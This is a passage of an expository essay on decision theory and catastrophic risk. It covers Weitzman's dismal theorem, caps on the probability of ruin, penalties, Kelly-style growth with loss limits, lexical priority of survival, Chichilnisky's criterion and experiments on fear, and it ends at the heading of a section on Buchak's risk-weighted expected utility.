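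Suppose the utility of consumption c is −1/c, and consumption may fall to 1/10, 1/100, or in general 1/10^k of its present level. An extra unit of consumption is worth 100^k times as much in the kth disaster as it is today. If the probability of the kth disaster shrinks like 1/10^(k²), these values multiplied by their probabilities are 10, 1, 1/1,000 and so on, and their sum is finite. If the probability shrinks only like 1/k⁴, the products eventually grow without limit. The agent would then give up any amount today to secure one more unit in the worst disasters, even if every disaster is unlikely and none reduces consumption to zero.

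Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on risk aversion. Weitzman (2011) answered such technical criticism by saying he was far more committed to the basic ideas of his approach than to the particulars. Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, distinguishes critics who think the result is irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis from those who dispute the fat tails. Millner himself replaces power utility with a more general function from the HARA family, which keeps welfare finite even when the tails are fat. For a plausible range of parameters, the value of a policy then depends little on the most extreme outcomes.

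One member of that family is −1/(c + b), with b a small positive number. At zero consumption its value is −1/b instead of minus infinity. It is the same function as x/(b + x) apart from its zero point and scale, so a planner who uses it to avoid the theorem's conclusion also chooses, by setting b, how much risk of ruin to accept. At present consumption, taken as 1, b = 0.001 allows a chance of ruin of up to 1 in 1,001, and b = 0.000001 allows about one in a million. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either number. Millner likewise concludes from the theorem that the real question is how a society should value catastrophic outcomes.

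## Caps on the probability of ruin

A planner could choose directly how much risk of ruin to accept, instead of letting a constant in her utility function determine it. She sets a cap, say 1%, rejects every option with a higher chance of ruin, and takes the remaining option with the highest expected value. No utility function represents this rule, although it looks like a sensible compromise between maximizing expected value and refusing all risk, and investors and engineers often work this way.

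### Safety-first rules

The rule grew out of the economist A. D. Roy's simpler proposal, in 1952, that an investor should put safety first and choose the portfolio with the lowest chance of falling below a disaster level. *Risks and Rewards Minimizing Shortfall Probability* recounts that he used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average. If a portfolio has an average return m and volatility σ, the chance of a return of d or lower is at most [σ/(m − d)]². Suppose disaster means losing 15%. The limit is 25% for a portfolio with an average return of 5% and a volatility of 10%, and 76% for one with an average return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, so Roy's investor prefers the first.

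Like the retiree's rule, Roy's can be represented by a utility of 1 for safety and 0 for disaster. It also ranks the slightest reduction in risk above any gain, as Snow objects. The economist Lester Telser avoided this by maximizing expected value while capping the chance of ruin.

In finance, the limit often applies to value-at-risk, which *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) defines as a quantile of the losses. The 1% value-at-risk is the smallest amount that losses exceed with a probability of at most 1%. A bank that keeps this figure at or below its capital has at most a 1% chance of losing more than its capital. Operations researchers call the general method chance-constrained programming. *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization* (Bordley and Pollock, 2008) lists applications in energy, water resources, chip manufacturing and insurance,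 among other fields.

### Why no utility function reproduces a cap

Suppose an agent caps her probability of ruin at 1%. Option A has a 1% chance of ruining her and otherwise gains her 100. Option B gains her 50 for certain. Option C has a 2% chance of ruining her and otherwise gains her nothing. If we count ruin as a gain of 0, so that only the cap guards against it, A has an expected gain of 99 and B has 50. Both are within the cap, so she prefers A.

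Now suppose that a fair coin decides whether she gets C or the option she has chosen.

| Option | Chance of ruin | Expected gain | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 99 | yes |
| B | 0% | 50 | yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 1.5% | 49.5 | no |
| Coin toss between B and C | 1% | 25 | yes |

She prefers A to B, but she prefers the coin toss with B to the coin toss with A. This violates independence, because both tosses include the same chance of C. If a utility function u fitted her first choice, it would satisfy

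0.01 u(ruin) + 0.99 u(100) > u(50)

Halving both sides and adding half the expected utility of C to each preserves the inequality, so an agent with this function would prefer the toss between A and C. The argument holds whatever finite values u assigns to ruin and to the gains, so giving ruin a very low utility does not help. It also works for any cap above zero, up to 50%, if C's chance of ruin is twice the cap. A cap of zero raises separate problems.

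Continuity fails with the same three options. The agent ranks A above B and B above C, so continuity requires some mixture of A and C that she likes exactly as much as B. But adding even a one in a billion chance of C to A raises the chance of ruin above 1%, which makes her prefer B. No mixture leaves her indifferent. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, says both failures occur because no increase in expected wealth can compensate for a small increase in risk beyond the cap. He credits the economist Karl Borch with noticing in 1968 that no utility function represents such a rule.

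### Cheap safety, coin tosses and forecasts

These violations lead to odd choices. Bordley and Pollock consider two designs for a product. One just meets the required probability of working safely, and the other always works safely but costs a penny more. An engineer who minimizes cost subject to the cap must choose the first. Bordley and Pollock note that a company could struggle to defend this choice in court if someone were injured.

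A capped agent may also want to choose between options by tossing a coin. Suppose she can keep what she has or take a bet with a 2% chance of ruin and a 98% chance of gaining 100. The bet exceeds her cap, but a fair coin toss between the bet and the status quo has a 1% chance of ruin, which is within her cap, and an expected gain of 49. She therefore prefers the toss to the status quo, although she would refuse the bet by itself. An expected-utility maximizer never gains by tossing a coin, since the average of two expected utilities cannot exceed the higher one.

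The strangest consequence concerns information. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which perfect information has a negative value under a chance constraint. Suppose that a town can build a flood wall for $1 million that holds back every flood except the worst, which has a 1% chance of coming, or a wall for $1 billion that holds back that one too. With a 1% cap on flooding, the council builds the cheap wall. If it could get a perfect forecast first, it would have to build the expensive wall whenever the forecast was for the worst flood, because the cheap wall would then fail for certain. Its expected cost would rise to

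0.99 × $1 million + 0.01 × $1,000 million = $10.99 million

If the council minimizes expected cost under the cap, it should pay up to $9.99 million to avoid hearing the forecast. The forecast looks harmful because the council's calculation includes the cost of the wall but not the cost of the flood. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau gives another numerical example of how hard it is to explain the value of information within this framework.

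### Replacing the cap with a penalty

An obvious repair is to subtract a cost for ruin. Arzac uses a theorem of Harry Markowitz about an investor who cares only about her expected wealth and her chance of ruin. If she accepts the axioms, she must rank options by

expected wealth − K × (chance of ruin)

for some fixed penalty K. Her utility then rises in a straight line with wealth, except for a drop of K at the ruin level. The theorem leaves no room for a cap, because an extra 0.1% chance of ruin must cost her the same whether her chance of ruin is already 0.5% or 1%.

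For a single problem, we can often find a penalty that gives the same choice as the cap. When the agent chooses between A and B, any penalty below 4,900 makes her choose A, as she does under the cap. But suppose she chooses between B and a gamble with a 2% chance of ruin and otherwise a gain of 1,000. The cap makes her choose B, and the penalty must be above 46,500 to give the same choice. If the gain is 1 million, the penalty must be above about 49 million. Ruin itself is the same in all these problems, so the fitted penalty cannot measure how bad she thinks ruin is.

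Sometimes no penalty works even for one problem. In Arzac's example, an investor who divides her money between two assets has three portfolios worth considering:

| Share in the first asset | Chance of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 0.89 |
| 67% | 55% | 0.97 |
| 100% | 75% | 1.12 |

With a cap of 60%, she chooses the middle portfolio. She would prefer it to the safest one only if the penalty were below 0.08/0.20 = 0.4, and to the riskiest only if the penalty were above 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, so no penalty satisfies both conditions. Arzac calls such a portfolio inefficient, since nobody whose utility function has this form would choose it.

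The problem disappears if returns follow a normal distribution and average returns are above the survival level. Arzac shows that some penalty then matches every capped choice. However, a coin toss between two normal portfolios is not normal, so a world with only normal portfolios lacks the mixtures that reveal the violation of independence. *On the "Bayesability" of chance-constrained programming problems* (1986) shows more generally that, for a finite set of options, no utility function can match the capped choices at every level of the cap if the option with the best expected result has any chance of missing the goal.

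### A capped retiree

A penalty can match a cap even in a complicated problem, as long as the starting point is fixed. *Maximizing Utility of Consumption Subject to a Constraint* (Bayraktar and Young, 2012) studies an investor who decides how much to spend and how much to put in a risky fund. She maximizes the expected utility of her spending until she dies or goes bankrupt, with her probability of going bankrupt before death capped at φ.

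They compare her with an investor who has no cap but suffers a penalty K if she goes bankrupt. Let J be the expected utility of spending under a plan and ψ the plan's chance of ruin. Suppose that the second investor's best plan, S\*, has a chance of ruin of exactly φ. Because S\* is best for her, any other plan S satisfies

J(S) − K ψ(S) ≤ J(S\*) − K φ

If a plan S respects the cap φ, its chance of ruin ψ(S) is at most φ, so J(S) cannot be greater than J(S\*). The best plan with the penalty, S\*, is therefore also the best plan with the cap. Bayraktar and Young prove that the chance of ruin falls continuously to zero as the penalty rises, so a suitable penalty exists for any cap below the chance of ruin the investor would choose without a cap. They find this penalty by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

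Their proof is for a given level of wealth, and the penalty changes with wealth. The table applies Bayraktar and Young's formulas to a retiree with the same interest rate, fund and yearly chance of death as the one who minimized her chance of ruin. Her utility rises with the fourth root of her spending, and without a cap she considers bankruptcy no worse than living on $20,000 a year until she dies. We can express the penalty as the income below $20,000 that would be as bad as bankruptcy.

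| Savings | Chance of ruin without a cap | Income as bad as bankruptcy, 5% cap | Income as bad as bankruptcy, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 55% | $1,300 | $310 |
| $500,000 | 36% | $2,600 | $620 |
| $1,000,000 | 20% | $5,200 | $1,240 |

Someone with $250,000 in savings who caps her probability of ruin at 5% behaves as if bankruptcy were as bad as living on $1,300 a year. With $1 million and the same cap, she behaves as if it were only as bad as living on $5,200 a year. An observer would conclude that she minds bankruptcy less as she gets richer, although neither her cap nor her utility from spending has changed. The bankruptcy penalty that would produce the same behavior as the cap also depends on the interest rate and the fund. If she keeps one penalty for life and her savings fall from $500,000 to $250,000, her chance of ruin rises from 5% to about 10.5%, and she would need a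 new penalty to restore the 5% cap.

### A lifetime limit from exponential utility

An agent who faces many bets may care less about the risk in each one than about her chance of ever being ruined. She can limit this chance without knowing what bets the future holds. Suppose that she accepts a bet with gain X (negative for a loss) only if

E[exp(−aX)] ≤ 1

where E means the expected value and a is a positive number. Consider the quantity exp(−a × capital), which starts at exp(−aw) if she has capital w. Each bet multiplies it by exp(−aX), which is at most 1 on average, so its expected value never rises. If she loses all her capital, the quantity is at least 1. Its expected value is therefore at least as large as her chance of ruin, which cannot exceed exp(−aw), however many bets she takes. The argument requires the condition to hold for each bet given what has happened before, as it does when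 the bets are independent.

With capital of 100 and a 1% limit, a is ln(100)/100, or about 0.046. On an even-money bet that wins 55% of the time, the largest stake s that passes the test satisfies

0.55 exp(−as) + 0.45 exp(as) = 1

so s = ln(0.55/0.45)/a, or about 4.4. The growth rule recommends a stake of 10.

An agent with utility −exp(−ax) applies the same test when she decides whether a bet is better than keeping her money. This utility function does represent her decisions to accept or refuse bets, but it does not reproduce the original cap. For example, she refuses option A, which would use up her entire lifetime allowance in a single bet. With capital of 100, a 1% chance of losing everything contributes 0.01 × exp(4.6) ≈ 1 to the left-hand side, and the chance of winning pushes the total above 1.

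The test also leaves open which acceptable bet she should choose. If she takes the one with the highest expected gain, she stakes 4.4 on the 55% bet, but she has again combined a ranking by expected value with a limit, which violates independence. An agent who maximizes exponential utility stakes only 2.2. Snow derived this choice from the limit itself by ranking bets by how much money the bettor could withdraw, whatever the outcome, without exceeding the limit. For the 55% bet, this amount reaches its maximum of about 0.11 at a stake of 2.2. A bettor who wants to live on her winnings has reason to rank bets this way, and she needs no theory of satisfaction to do so.

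Snow also considered bets that grow with wealth. If ruin means falling to a capital of 1, an agent with capital of 100 and a 1% limit can use the utility function −1/x instead. The two functions enforce the same limit at first and then diverge:

| Capital | Largest stake, exponential | Limit on future chance of ruin | Largest stake, −1/x | Limit on future chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4 | 10% | 5 | 2% |
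| 100 | 4.4 | 1% | 10 | 1% |
| 200 | 4.4 | 0.01% | 20 | 0.5% |

The exponential agent keeps her stakes the same as her wealth changes. The agent with utility −1/x adjusts hers, but her limit on the probability of ruin still ends up below 1% as her capital grows. Snow proves that some decline in this limit is unavoidable for any agent who judges each bet without knowing what will come next. If she runs some risk of ruin now and could still run a 1% risk from every larger fortune she might reach, her total risk from today would exceed 1%.

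### Why a ruin limit requires a ceiling

The exponential function and −1/x are both bounded above, which Snow shows is exactly what a lifetime limit on the probability of ruin requires. Any such function can be scaled so that ruin has utility 0 and the upper bound is 1. If an agent accepts only bets that do not lower her expected utility, her expected utility never falls below its starting value, u(w). It also cannot exceed her chance of having avoided ruin, because no outcome has a utility above 1. Her chance of ever being ruined is therefore at most 1 − u(w).

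Without a ceiling, no such limit exists, because a large enough prize outweighs any chance of ruin short of certainty. A ceiling is therefore necessary and sufficient for this kind of limit. The limit equals the highest chance of ruin that a bounded agent accepts in a single bet. Snow's result is that her total chance of ruin never exceeds this limit, however many acceptable bets she takes in sequence.

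This gives a reason to adopt a bounded utility function even to someone who hasn't first accepted the axioms or consulted her feelings about wealth. A woman who wants unlimited riches could use one to keep her chance of ruin below 1%. But the 1% limit fixes only the utility of her present wealth, and many curves share that value. Snow suggests choosing among them by also considering smaller disasters. The chance of ever falling from a fortune s to a lower fortune d is at most [1 − u(s)]/[1 − u(d)], so she can choose a curve that also limits her chance of losing her gains.

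### Growth with a limit on losses

A bettor may want her wealth to grow as fast as possible, subject to a limit on how far it ever falls. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, maximize the growth rate while keeping the probability that wealth ever falls below a fraction α of its starting value under β. That probability depends on the bets in a complicated way, so they replace the limit with a stricter condition that is easier to check:

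E[(growth factor)^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = ln β / ln α

The proof is like the one for exponential utility, but uses wealth raised to the power −λ in place of exp(−a × capital). If the bettor wants less than a 10% chance of ever losing more than 30% of her wealth, λ is 6.46. The same condition keeps her chance of ever losing more than half below 0.5^6.46, or about 1.1%.

On the even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, she can then stake only about 5.4% of her wealth, instead of 20% under the growth rule. Her wealth grows by about 0.9% a round instead of 2%. In simulations, Busseti and colleagues found that their bound was reasonably close to the actual risk, and that for a given risk of loss their method gave faster growth than staking a fixed fraction of the growth-rule stake. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) uses the same condition and lets the bettor choose the danger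 level.

Busseti and colleagues interpret λ as a measure of risk aversion, but the bettor isn't maximizing the power utility −x^(−λ), where x is her wealth after a round divided by her wealth before it. That utility would lead her to stake only 2.7%. If we convert her limit into a penalty, she maximizes the expected value of ln x − k x^(−λ). The number k depends on the bet, and it is zero when the bet is so good or so safe that the limit doesn't constrain her. The logarithm and the power function are both utility functions, but no fixed combination of them reproduces all her choices.

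### Caps as a stand-in for a penalty

Defenders of expected utility can reply that nobody has a cap as a basic preference. A planner sets a cap at 1% because she has a rough idea of what she could gain by accepting more risk, and she would raise it if the gains were much larger. Arzac reports that advocates of chance constraints concede this. He recommends that an investor work out what she could achieve at every level of the cap, then discard the inefficient portfolios and choose among the rest. He concludes that if she accepts expected-utility theory, she should not use a fixed cap.

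There are still good practical reasons to use a cap. An engineer may know how to estimate the chance that a bridge fails but not how to assign a utility to its failure. A cap also gives an employee or a computer program an instruction that others can check. As a compromise, Bordley and Pollock propose that engineers maximize the probability that a design meets every safety constraint and also reaches an uncertain performance target. The chance of reaching the target serves as the utility of performance, so the method satisfies the axioms, and engineers need to estimate only probabilities.

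Experts have disagreed about how well caps work even as approximations. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people used it with the necessary care. *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* objected that they had condemned the whole method because of one artificial example, which they had also analyzed incorrectly.

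The penny example strongly supports the view that nobody's real preference is a bare cap, since hardly anyone would refuse to pay a penny to remove a 1% chance of ruin. But a person could combine a cap with a penalty. Suppose she subtracts 1,000 times the chance of ruin from the expected gain, and also refuses any chance above 1%. She gladly pays the penny, because doing so removes a penalty of 10. She still prefers A to B, by 89 to 50, and still reverses her preference when each is mixed with C. The absurdity of the bare cap therefore does not show that every sensible preference of this kind reduces to a penalty.

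If some prize would persuade a person to exceed her cap, the cap is a stand-in for a penalty on ruin, and the penalty may describe her better. But many people adopt a cap because they don't want any prize, however large, to persuade them to risk everything. A fixed penalty rules that out only if utility also has a ceiling, as in the doubling gamble.

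## Survival as an absolute priority

An agent who does not want any prize to tempt her into risking everything can rank survival ahead of every other aim. Between two options, she chooses the one with the lower chance of ruin and compares their expected values only if the chances are equal. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words in a similar way, by the first letter and then by the second only when the first letters match.

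### Two utilities in place of one

This agent obeys independence, unlike the agent with a 1% cap on the chance of ruin. Suppose option A has a 1% chance of ruin and otherwise gains 100, option B gains 50 for certain, and option C has a 2% chance of ruin and otherwise gains nothing. The capped agent prefers A to B, but she prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, because the toss between A and C has a 1.5% chance of ruin, which exceeds her cap. The survival-first agent prefers B to A because B carries no risk, and she prefers the toss between B and C because its chance of ruin is only 1%. Mixing two options with a third in the same proportion shrinks the differences in their chances of ruin and expected values by the same factor, so it never changes which one she prefers.

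Continuity fails, however, as it does under maxipok, because she prefers the status quo to every lottery between the better state and ruin.

No assignment of real numbers to lotteries reproduces her ranking, even if the numbers don't have to be averages. The economist Gérard Debreu published the argument in 1954. For each chance of ruin p below 1, take two lotteries with that chance, one that otherwise gains nothing and one that otherwise gains 1. She prefers the second, so its number must be higher, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. The intervals for different values of p cannot overlap, because she prefers any lottery with a lower chance of ruin to any lottery with a higher one. Each interval therefore contains a different fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as values of p. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there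 are fractions.

Two utilities can represent an agent who gives survival absolute priority, which one utility cannot do. The first is 0 for ruin and 1 for everything else, so its average is the chance of survival. The second is 1 for the better state and 0 for ruin and the status quo. The agent chooses the option with the higher average on the first utility and uses the second only to break ties. A lottery with a 0.05% chance of ruin and a 60% chance of the better state averages 0.9995 on the first utility and 0.6 on the second. The status quo averages 1 and 0, so she keeps it, although the agent with a utility of −999 for ruin accepted this lottery. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that any preferences that satisfy the other axioms but not continuity can be represented in this way, by a ranked list of utilities.

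A defender of the reduction can largely account for this case. The agent still averages utilities and differs from an ordinary maximizer only in caring infinitely more about survival than about anything else, which looks like a difference in values. But she does not maximize expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which requires a single utility function.

### A utility of minus infinity

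An agent whose single utility function gives ruin a utility of minus infinity, as the logarithm does, refuses any chance of ruin when a safe option is available, just as the survival-first agent does. Using one function in this way may seem simpler than making survival a separate priority.

The two agents differ when no option is safe. If ruin has a utility of minus infinity, any chance of it makes the expected utility minus infinity, so a 1% risk, a 50% risk and certain ruin all score the same. A patient with a 50% chance of dying would have no reason to accept a free treatment that lowers it to 1%. Independence fails as well as continuity. An agent with this utility function prefers a safe option to certain ruin, but if we mix each with the same chance of ruin, both mixtures score minus infinity and the preference disappears.

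The ranked pair of utilities solves this problem, because the chance of survival is 99% in one case and 50% in the other. Another solution is to compare gaps between utilities instead of the utilities themselves. The philosopher Paul Bartha developed this idea, called relative utility, in 2007 while writing on Pascal's wager, in which the prize is infinite. On a scale from ruin to the status quo, a lottery with a 1% chance of ruin and a 99% chance of the status quo lies 99% of the way up, and one with a 50% chance of each lies halfway. These ratios are meaningful even when the gap from ruin to the status quo is infinitely larger than the gap from the status quo to the better state.

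Another repair replaces minus infinity with an infinite number that obeys ordinary arithmetic. This requires an infinitesimal ε, which Hammond (2015) describes in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans* as greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If ruin has utility −1/ε, a 1% risk of ruin contributes −0.01/ε to expected utility and a 50% risk contributes −0.5/ε, which is fifty times as much. With ordinary probabilities, this gives the same ranking as the pair of utilities.

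The ranking changes if probabilities can be infinitesimal too. A 3ε chance of an outcome with utility −1/ε lowers expected utility by exactly 3, so a large enough prize can outweigh it. Hammond's own theory gives infinitesimal probabilities to very rare events but keeps every utility finite. An agent who follows it compares options by their ordinary expected utility and considers very rare events, including catastrophes, only to break ties. Neither version helps much with real dangers, because a one in a billion chance of extinction is tiny but not infinitesimal.

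### When every option carries some risk

The main practical objection to lexical priority is that the second utility, which measures value, would almost never affect a choice, because two real options almost never have exactly the same chance of ruin. Suppose a government can spend a sum on eradicating malaria or on a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one part in 10^15. If survival has absolute priority, the government must choose the project, however much good eradicating malaria would do.

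An agent who ignores small differences in risk can violate transitivity. Suppose she treats chances of ruin as equal when they differ by less than one in a million, and then compares value. Given 20,001 options, each half a millionth riskier than the one before and slightly more valuable, she prefers each option to its predecessor. But the last is a percentage point riskier than the first, so she prefers the first to the last. If she instead rounds every chance below one in a million down to zero, she violates independence in the same way as an agent with a cap, since mixing options can move a chance across that threshold.

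Defenders of continuity add that nobody lives by such a priority, and their usual example is the $10 bill in the street. Kenneth Arrow gave a starker example in 1966. Most people prefer 5 cents to 2 cents, and 2 cents to death, so by continuity they should prefer 5 cents with a small enough chance of death to 2 cents for certain. Arrow admitted that this might sound "outrageous at first blush". Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011) calculate in *Valuing life* how small the chance would have to be. If preventing one death is worth $5.5 million, a figure that the US Environmental Protection Agency used in 2004, an extra 3 cents compensates for a risk of about 5 in a billion.

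Such figures come partly from wages. If lumberjacks earn an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them each year, economists infer that 1,000 workers would together give up $1 million to prevent one death. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) rejects this inference, citing the economist Peter Dorman, who finds no evidence that workers demand such a premium. The objection weakens the dollar figure more than the case for continuity, which needs only the premise that people accept some risk of death for some modest gain. But the choices of workers who don't know the risk, or have no other job available, are poor evidence for that premise too.

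A defender of absolute priority may answer that these are risks to individuals, and that extinction is different. Finkel and Johnson likewise stress, in writing about health and safety regulation, that a society's choice about many lives differs greatly in scale from a person's choice about her own. When someone dies, most of what she cared about continues without her, and she would have died eventually anyway, but neither is true of humanity in the same way.

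With 8 billion people alive, a one in 8 billion chance of extinction amounts to one expected death among them. If extinction were no worse than the sum of those deaths, a society that would accept one expected death for some benefit, such as a new road, should accept that chance of extinction for the same benefit. Extinction is surely worse, because it also prevents all future lives. If it is a million times worse, the acceptable chance falls to one in 8 × 10^15. The argument from scale gives extinction a finite weight, so it can make the acceptable chance as small as we like, but never zero.

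A defender of absolute priority must hold that extinction differs in kind from every lesser disaster. Suppose one policy is certain to leave 1,000 survivors, whose descendants will live in misery forever, and another leads to a flourishing world but carries a one in a trillion chance of extinction. Absolute priority requires her to choose the first. She could avoid this by counting permanent collapse as ruin too, but the same problem would arise wherever she drew the new line, because she would have to choose a society certain to stay barely above it over a flourishing one with a tiny risk of falling barely below.

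### Chichilnisky's criterion

Graciela Chichilnisky has tried to give catastrophes a weight that does not vanish as they become less likely, while still letting other things count. In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, Chichilnisky (2000) describes a lottery by its outcome in each possible state of the world. She calls a ranking *insensitive to rare events* if, whenever it puts lottery x above lottery y, there is some probability threshold such that x still ranks above y after any change to the outcomes of both on any event less likely than the threshold.

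Expected utility is insensitive in this sense if utility is bounded. Suppose all utilities lie between −1 and 1, and the expected utility of x exceeds that of y by 0.01. Changing the outcomes on an event with a probability of 0.002 can move each expected utility by at most 2 × 0.002 = 0.004. Even if x loses that much and y gains it, x stays ahead. In general, if utilities lie between −K and K and the gap is d, x stays ahead after any such change on an event with a probability below d/(4K).

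She replaces the standard axioms with three of her own:

1. The ranking is linear and continuous in the utilities that a lottery gives in the various states.
2. The ranking is sensitive to rare events, meaning that it is not insensitive in the sense just defined.
3. The ranking is sensitive to frequent events, so rare ones are not all that matters.

Expected utility satisfies the first and third axioms but not the second. Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, traces the conflict to Arrow's axiom of *monotone continuity*. The axiom concerns sequences of events in which each event is contained in the one before and no state is common to all of them, such as "a number above 1 comes up", "a number above 2 comes up" and so on. It requires that an agent who prefers a to b still prefers a after we replace its outcome with death on an event far enough along the sequence. Chichilnisky argues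 that a ranking satisfies this axiom exactly when it is insensitive to rare events, and so she rejects the axiom. Monotone continuity differs from the continuity axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.

Any ranking that satisfies her three axioms has the form

W(x) = λ × (expected utility of x) + (1 − λ) × φ(x)

where λ is between 0 and 1. The second term, φ, puts all its weight on events that are as improbable as we like. If there are infinitely many numbered states, φ can be the level at which the utility of x settles as the numbers grow.

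Suppose that state 1 has a probability of 1/2, state 2 has 1/4, state 3 has 1/8 and so on. An agent with λ = 0.99 gives ruin a utility of −999, the status quo 0 and the better state 1. She considers a lottery that leads to the better state in states 1 to 30 and to ruin in every later state. The chance of ruin is 1/2^30, or about one in a billion, so the expected utility is almost exactly 1. But φ is −999, so

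W = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−999) = −9

and she refuses. If ruin began only after state 300, the chance would be about one in 10^90 and W would still be −9. The second term works like a fixed charge of about 10 for allowing the catastrophe at all.

She would still accept if the prize had a utility above about 10.1. Chichilnisky answers Arrow's example by arguing that a person may refuse to take any risk of death for a cent, yet accept a small risk for a billion dollars or for a medicine that could cure her cancer. Chichilnisky's criterion therefore falls between expected utility and absolute priority.

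A fixed penalty has the odd effect that the agent would give up a great deal to eliminate the possibility of ruin but almost nothing to make ruin much less likely. In the example, moving the start of ruin from state 31 to state 301 makes the lottery far safer but raises W by only about a millionth, while removing the last remote possibility of ruin raises W by about 10.

Her choice also depends on which states contain the ruin. Suppose it occurs only in state 30, which again has probability 1/2^30, or about one in a billion. The utility then settles at 1 as the state number grows, φ is 1, W is about 1, and she accepts. The two lotteries offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, yet she refuses one and accepts the other. She therefore cannot decide from the probability of ruin alone, and no utility function on outcomes can reproduce her choices.

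Another drawback, Hammond points out, is that the second term is not *countably additive*. Mathematicians normally require the probability of an infinite list of separate events to equal the sum of their probabilities, but the second term gives no weight to any single state and full weight to all of them together. Hammond notes that Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms did not guarantee countable additivity either, and that Arrow and others added an axiom to secure it. He conjectures that another theory could handle catastrophes while keeping countable additivity, but leaves this to future research. Calculation is also difficult when the outcome alternates forever between ruin and the better state as the numbers grow, because the utility never settles on a value. Chichilnisky shows that extending φ to such lotteries requires the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees an extension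 exists but gives no formula for it.

A defender of expected utility can object to the word "insensitive", because the threshold in the definition depends on the two lotteries and on how bad ruin is. Consider the agent with a utility of −999 for ruin and no second term. If someone offers her a 1 in 2,000 chance of the better state with a one in a million chance of ruin, the expected utility is 0.0005 − 0.000999, so the small chance of ruin is enough to make her refuse. If her utility for ruin were minus a trillion, far smaller chances would change her decision. Expected utility weights every outcome in proportion to its probability, however small. It lacks only a penalty that stays the same as the probability shrinks toward zero, and its defenders see no reason to add one.

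One of Chichilnisky's own examples supports this reply. She describes an electric company that wants to maximize the power it expects to deliver while minimizing the probability of a blackout. If the company subtracts a fixed amount for each percentage point of blackout risk, it is maximizing expected utility with a utility function that drops at a blackout, so it doesn't need a second term.

### Forty years in a locked room

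In *The influence of fear in decisions* (2009), Chanel and Chichilnisky tested whether a catastrophic outcome changes the way people choose. Fifty graduate students in France, each paid a flat 15 euros, imagined that kidnappers would lock them alone in a room with nothing to do and let them choose between lotteries that would determine how long they were held. The experimenters dropped eight students for inconsistent answers, leaving 42.

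The students first compared two lotteries. One gave a one in three chance of a three-month stay, and otherwise a two-month stay. The other gave a one in three chance of a longer stay, and otherwise a one-month stay. The students filled in the longer stay that made the two lotteries equally bad. They then repeated the comparison, using each answer in place of the three months, which produced six lengths, each worse than the last by the same amount. Finally, for each intermediate length, they stated what chance of the longest stay, with three months otherwise, would be as bad as that length for certain.

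Finally, the experimenters replaced the longest stay with 40 years and asked the same question about the third length. If that length was six months and a stay is bad in proportion to its duration, the answer should be 3/477, or about 0.6%.

| Chance of 40 years that the student accepted | Students |
|---|---|
| Within a factor of five of the prediction | 17 |
| Less than a fifth of the prediction, but above zero | 9 |
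| Zero | 10 |
| More than five times the prediction | 6 |

Read literally, the ten answers of zero mean that these students were indifferent between three months and a longer stay, which makes no sense. Chanel and Chichilnisky argue that only the new criterion can account for these answers, but lexical priority fits them at least as well. A student who would not accept any chance of 40 years has no point of indifference to report, and zero is the closest answer she can give when the form requires a number.

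Expected utility theory can explain the nine low answers, which ranged from 0.001% to 0.1% when the prediction was between 0.7% and 2.1%. The prediction assumes that badness grows in proportion to the time lost, from a few months up to 40 years. A student who thinks that losing most of her adult life is 50 times as bad as that assumption implies should give an answer 50 times lower, and she may still be maximizing expected utility.

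Chanel and Chichilnisky conclude that all 42 students fit the new criterion. This is a weak test, because λ and φ can differ from one student to the next. The criterion also does not easily explain the students who accepted a roughly 50% chance of 40 years in the room, because extra weight on a catastrophe should lower the acceptable chance. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that fear had confused these students. The benchmark, which they call the expected-utility framework, includes theories in which people transform probabilities before averaging. Only five of the 42 students strictly followed expected utility in the earlier questions, and all five gave the answer it predicts for the 40-year question.

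*Valuing life* reports another experiment, which posed a hypothetical choice. In 1998, members of a research center in quantitative economics were asked whether they would swallow one pill from a billion identical ones, one of which was lethal, in return for €152,450. Of the 64 who replied, 33 refused. When the question was repeated in 2009, 77 of 120 refused.

Under expected utility, each refusal implies that the person values her life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output in 1998. Chanel and Chichilnisky take this as evidence against the theory. They concede that a utility function with no lower bound could fit such refusals, but reject it because it brings back the St. Petersburg paradox. A function with a lower bound also fits them if it assigns death a loss more than a billion times as large as the gain from the prize.

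The figure is absurd mainly because the same people accept larger risks for much less. By common estimates, driving a few hundred meters carries about a one in a billion chance of death. Of the 57 people who answered in both years, 12 switched from accepting to refusing, several after having children, and three switched the other way. One of those three explained that everyday life already involved much bigger risks without such a high reward.

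## Risk-weighted expected utility

Someone can refuse a dangerous bet without thinking that ruin is especially bad, because she may care more about how badly things could go than about how well they could go. The philosopher Lara Buchak built risk-weighted expected utility theory around this attitude. In it, utility measures only how much outcomes matter to the agent, and a separate risk function determines how much weight the agent gives to the worse ones. Two people who agree about how bad and how likely ruin is can therefore still disagree about whether to take a bet.

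### Buchak's formula

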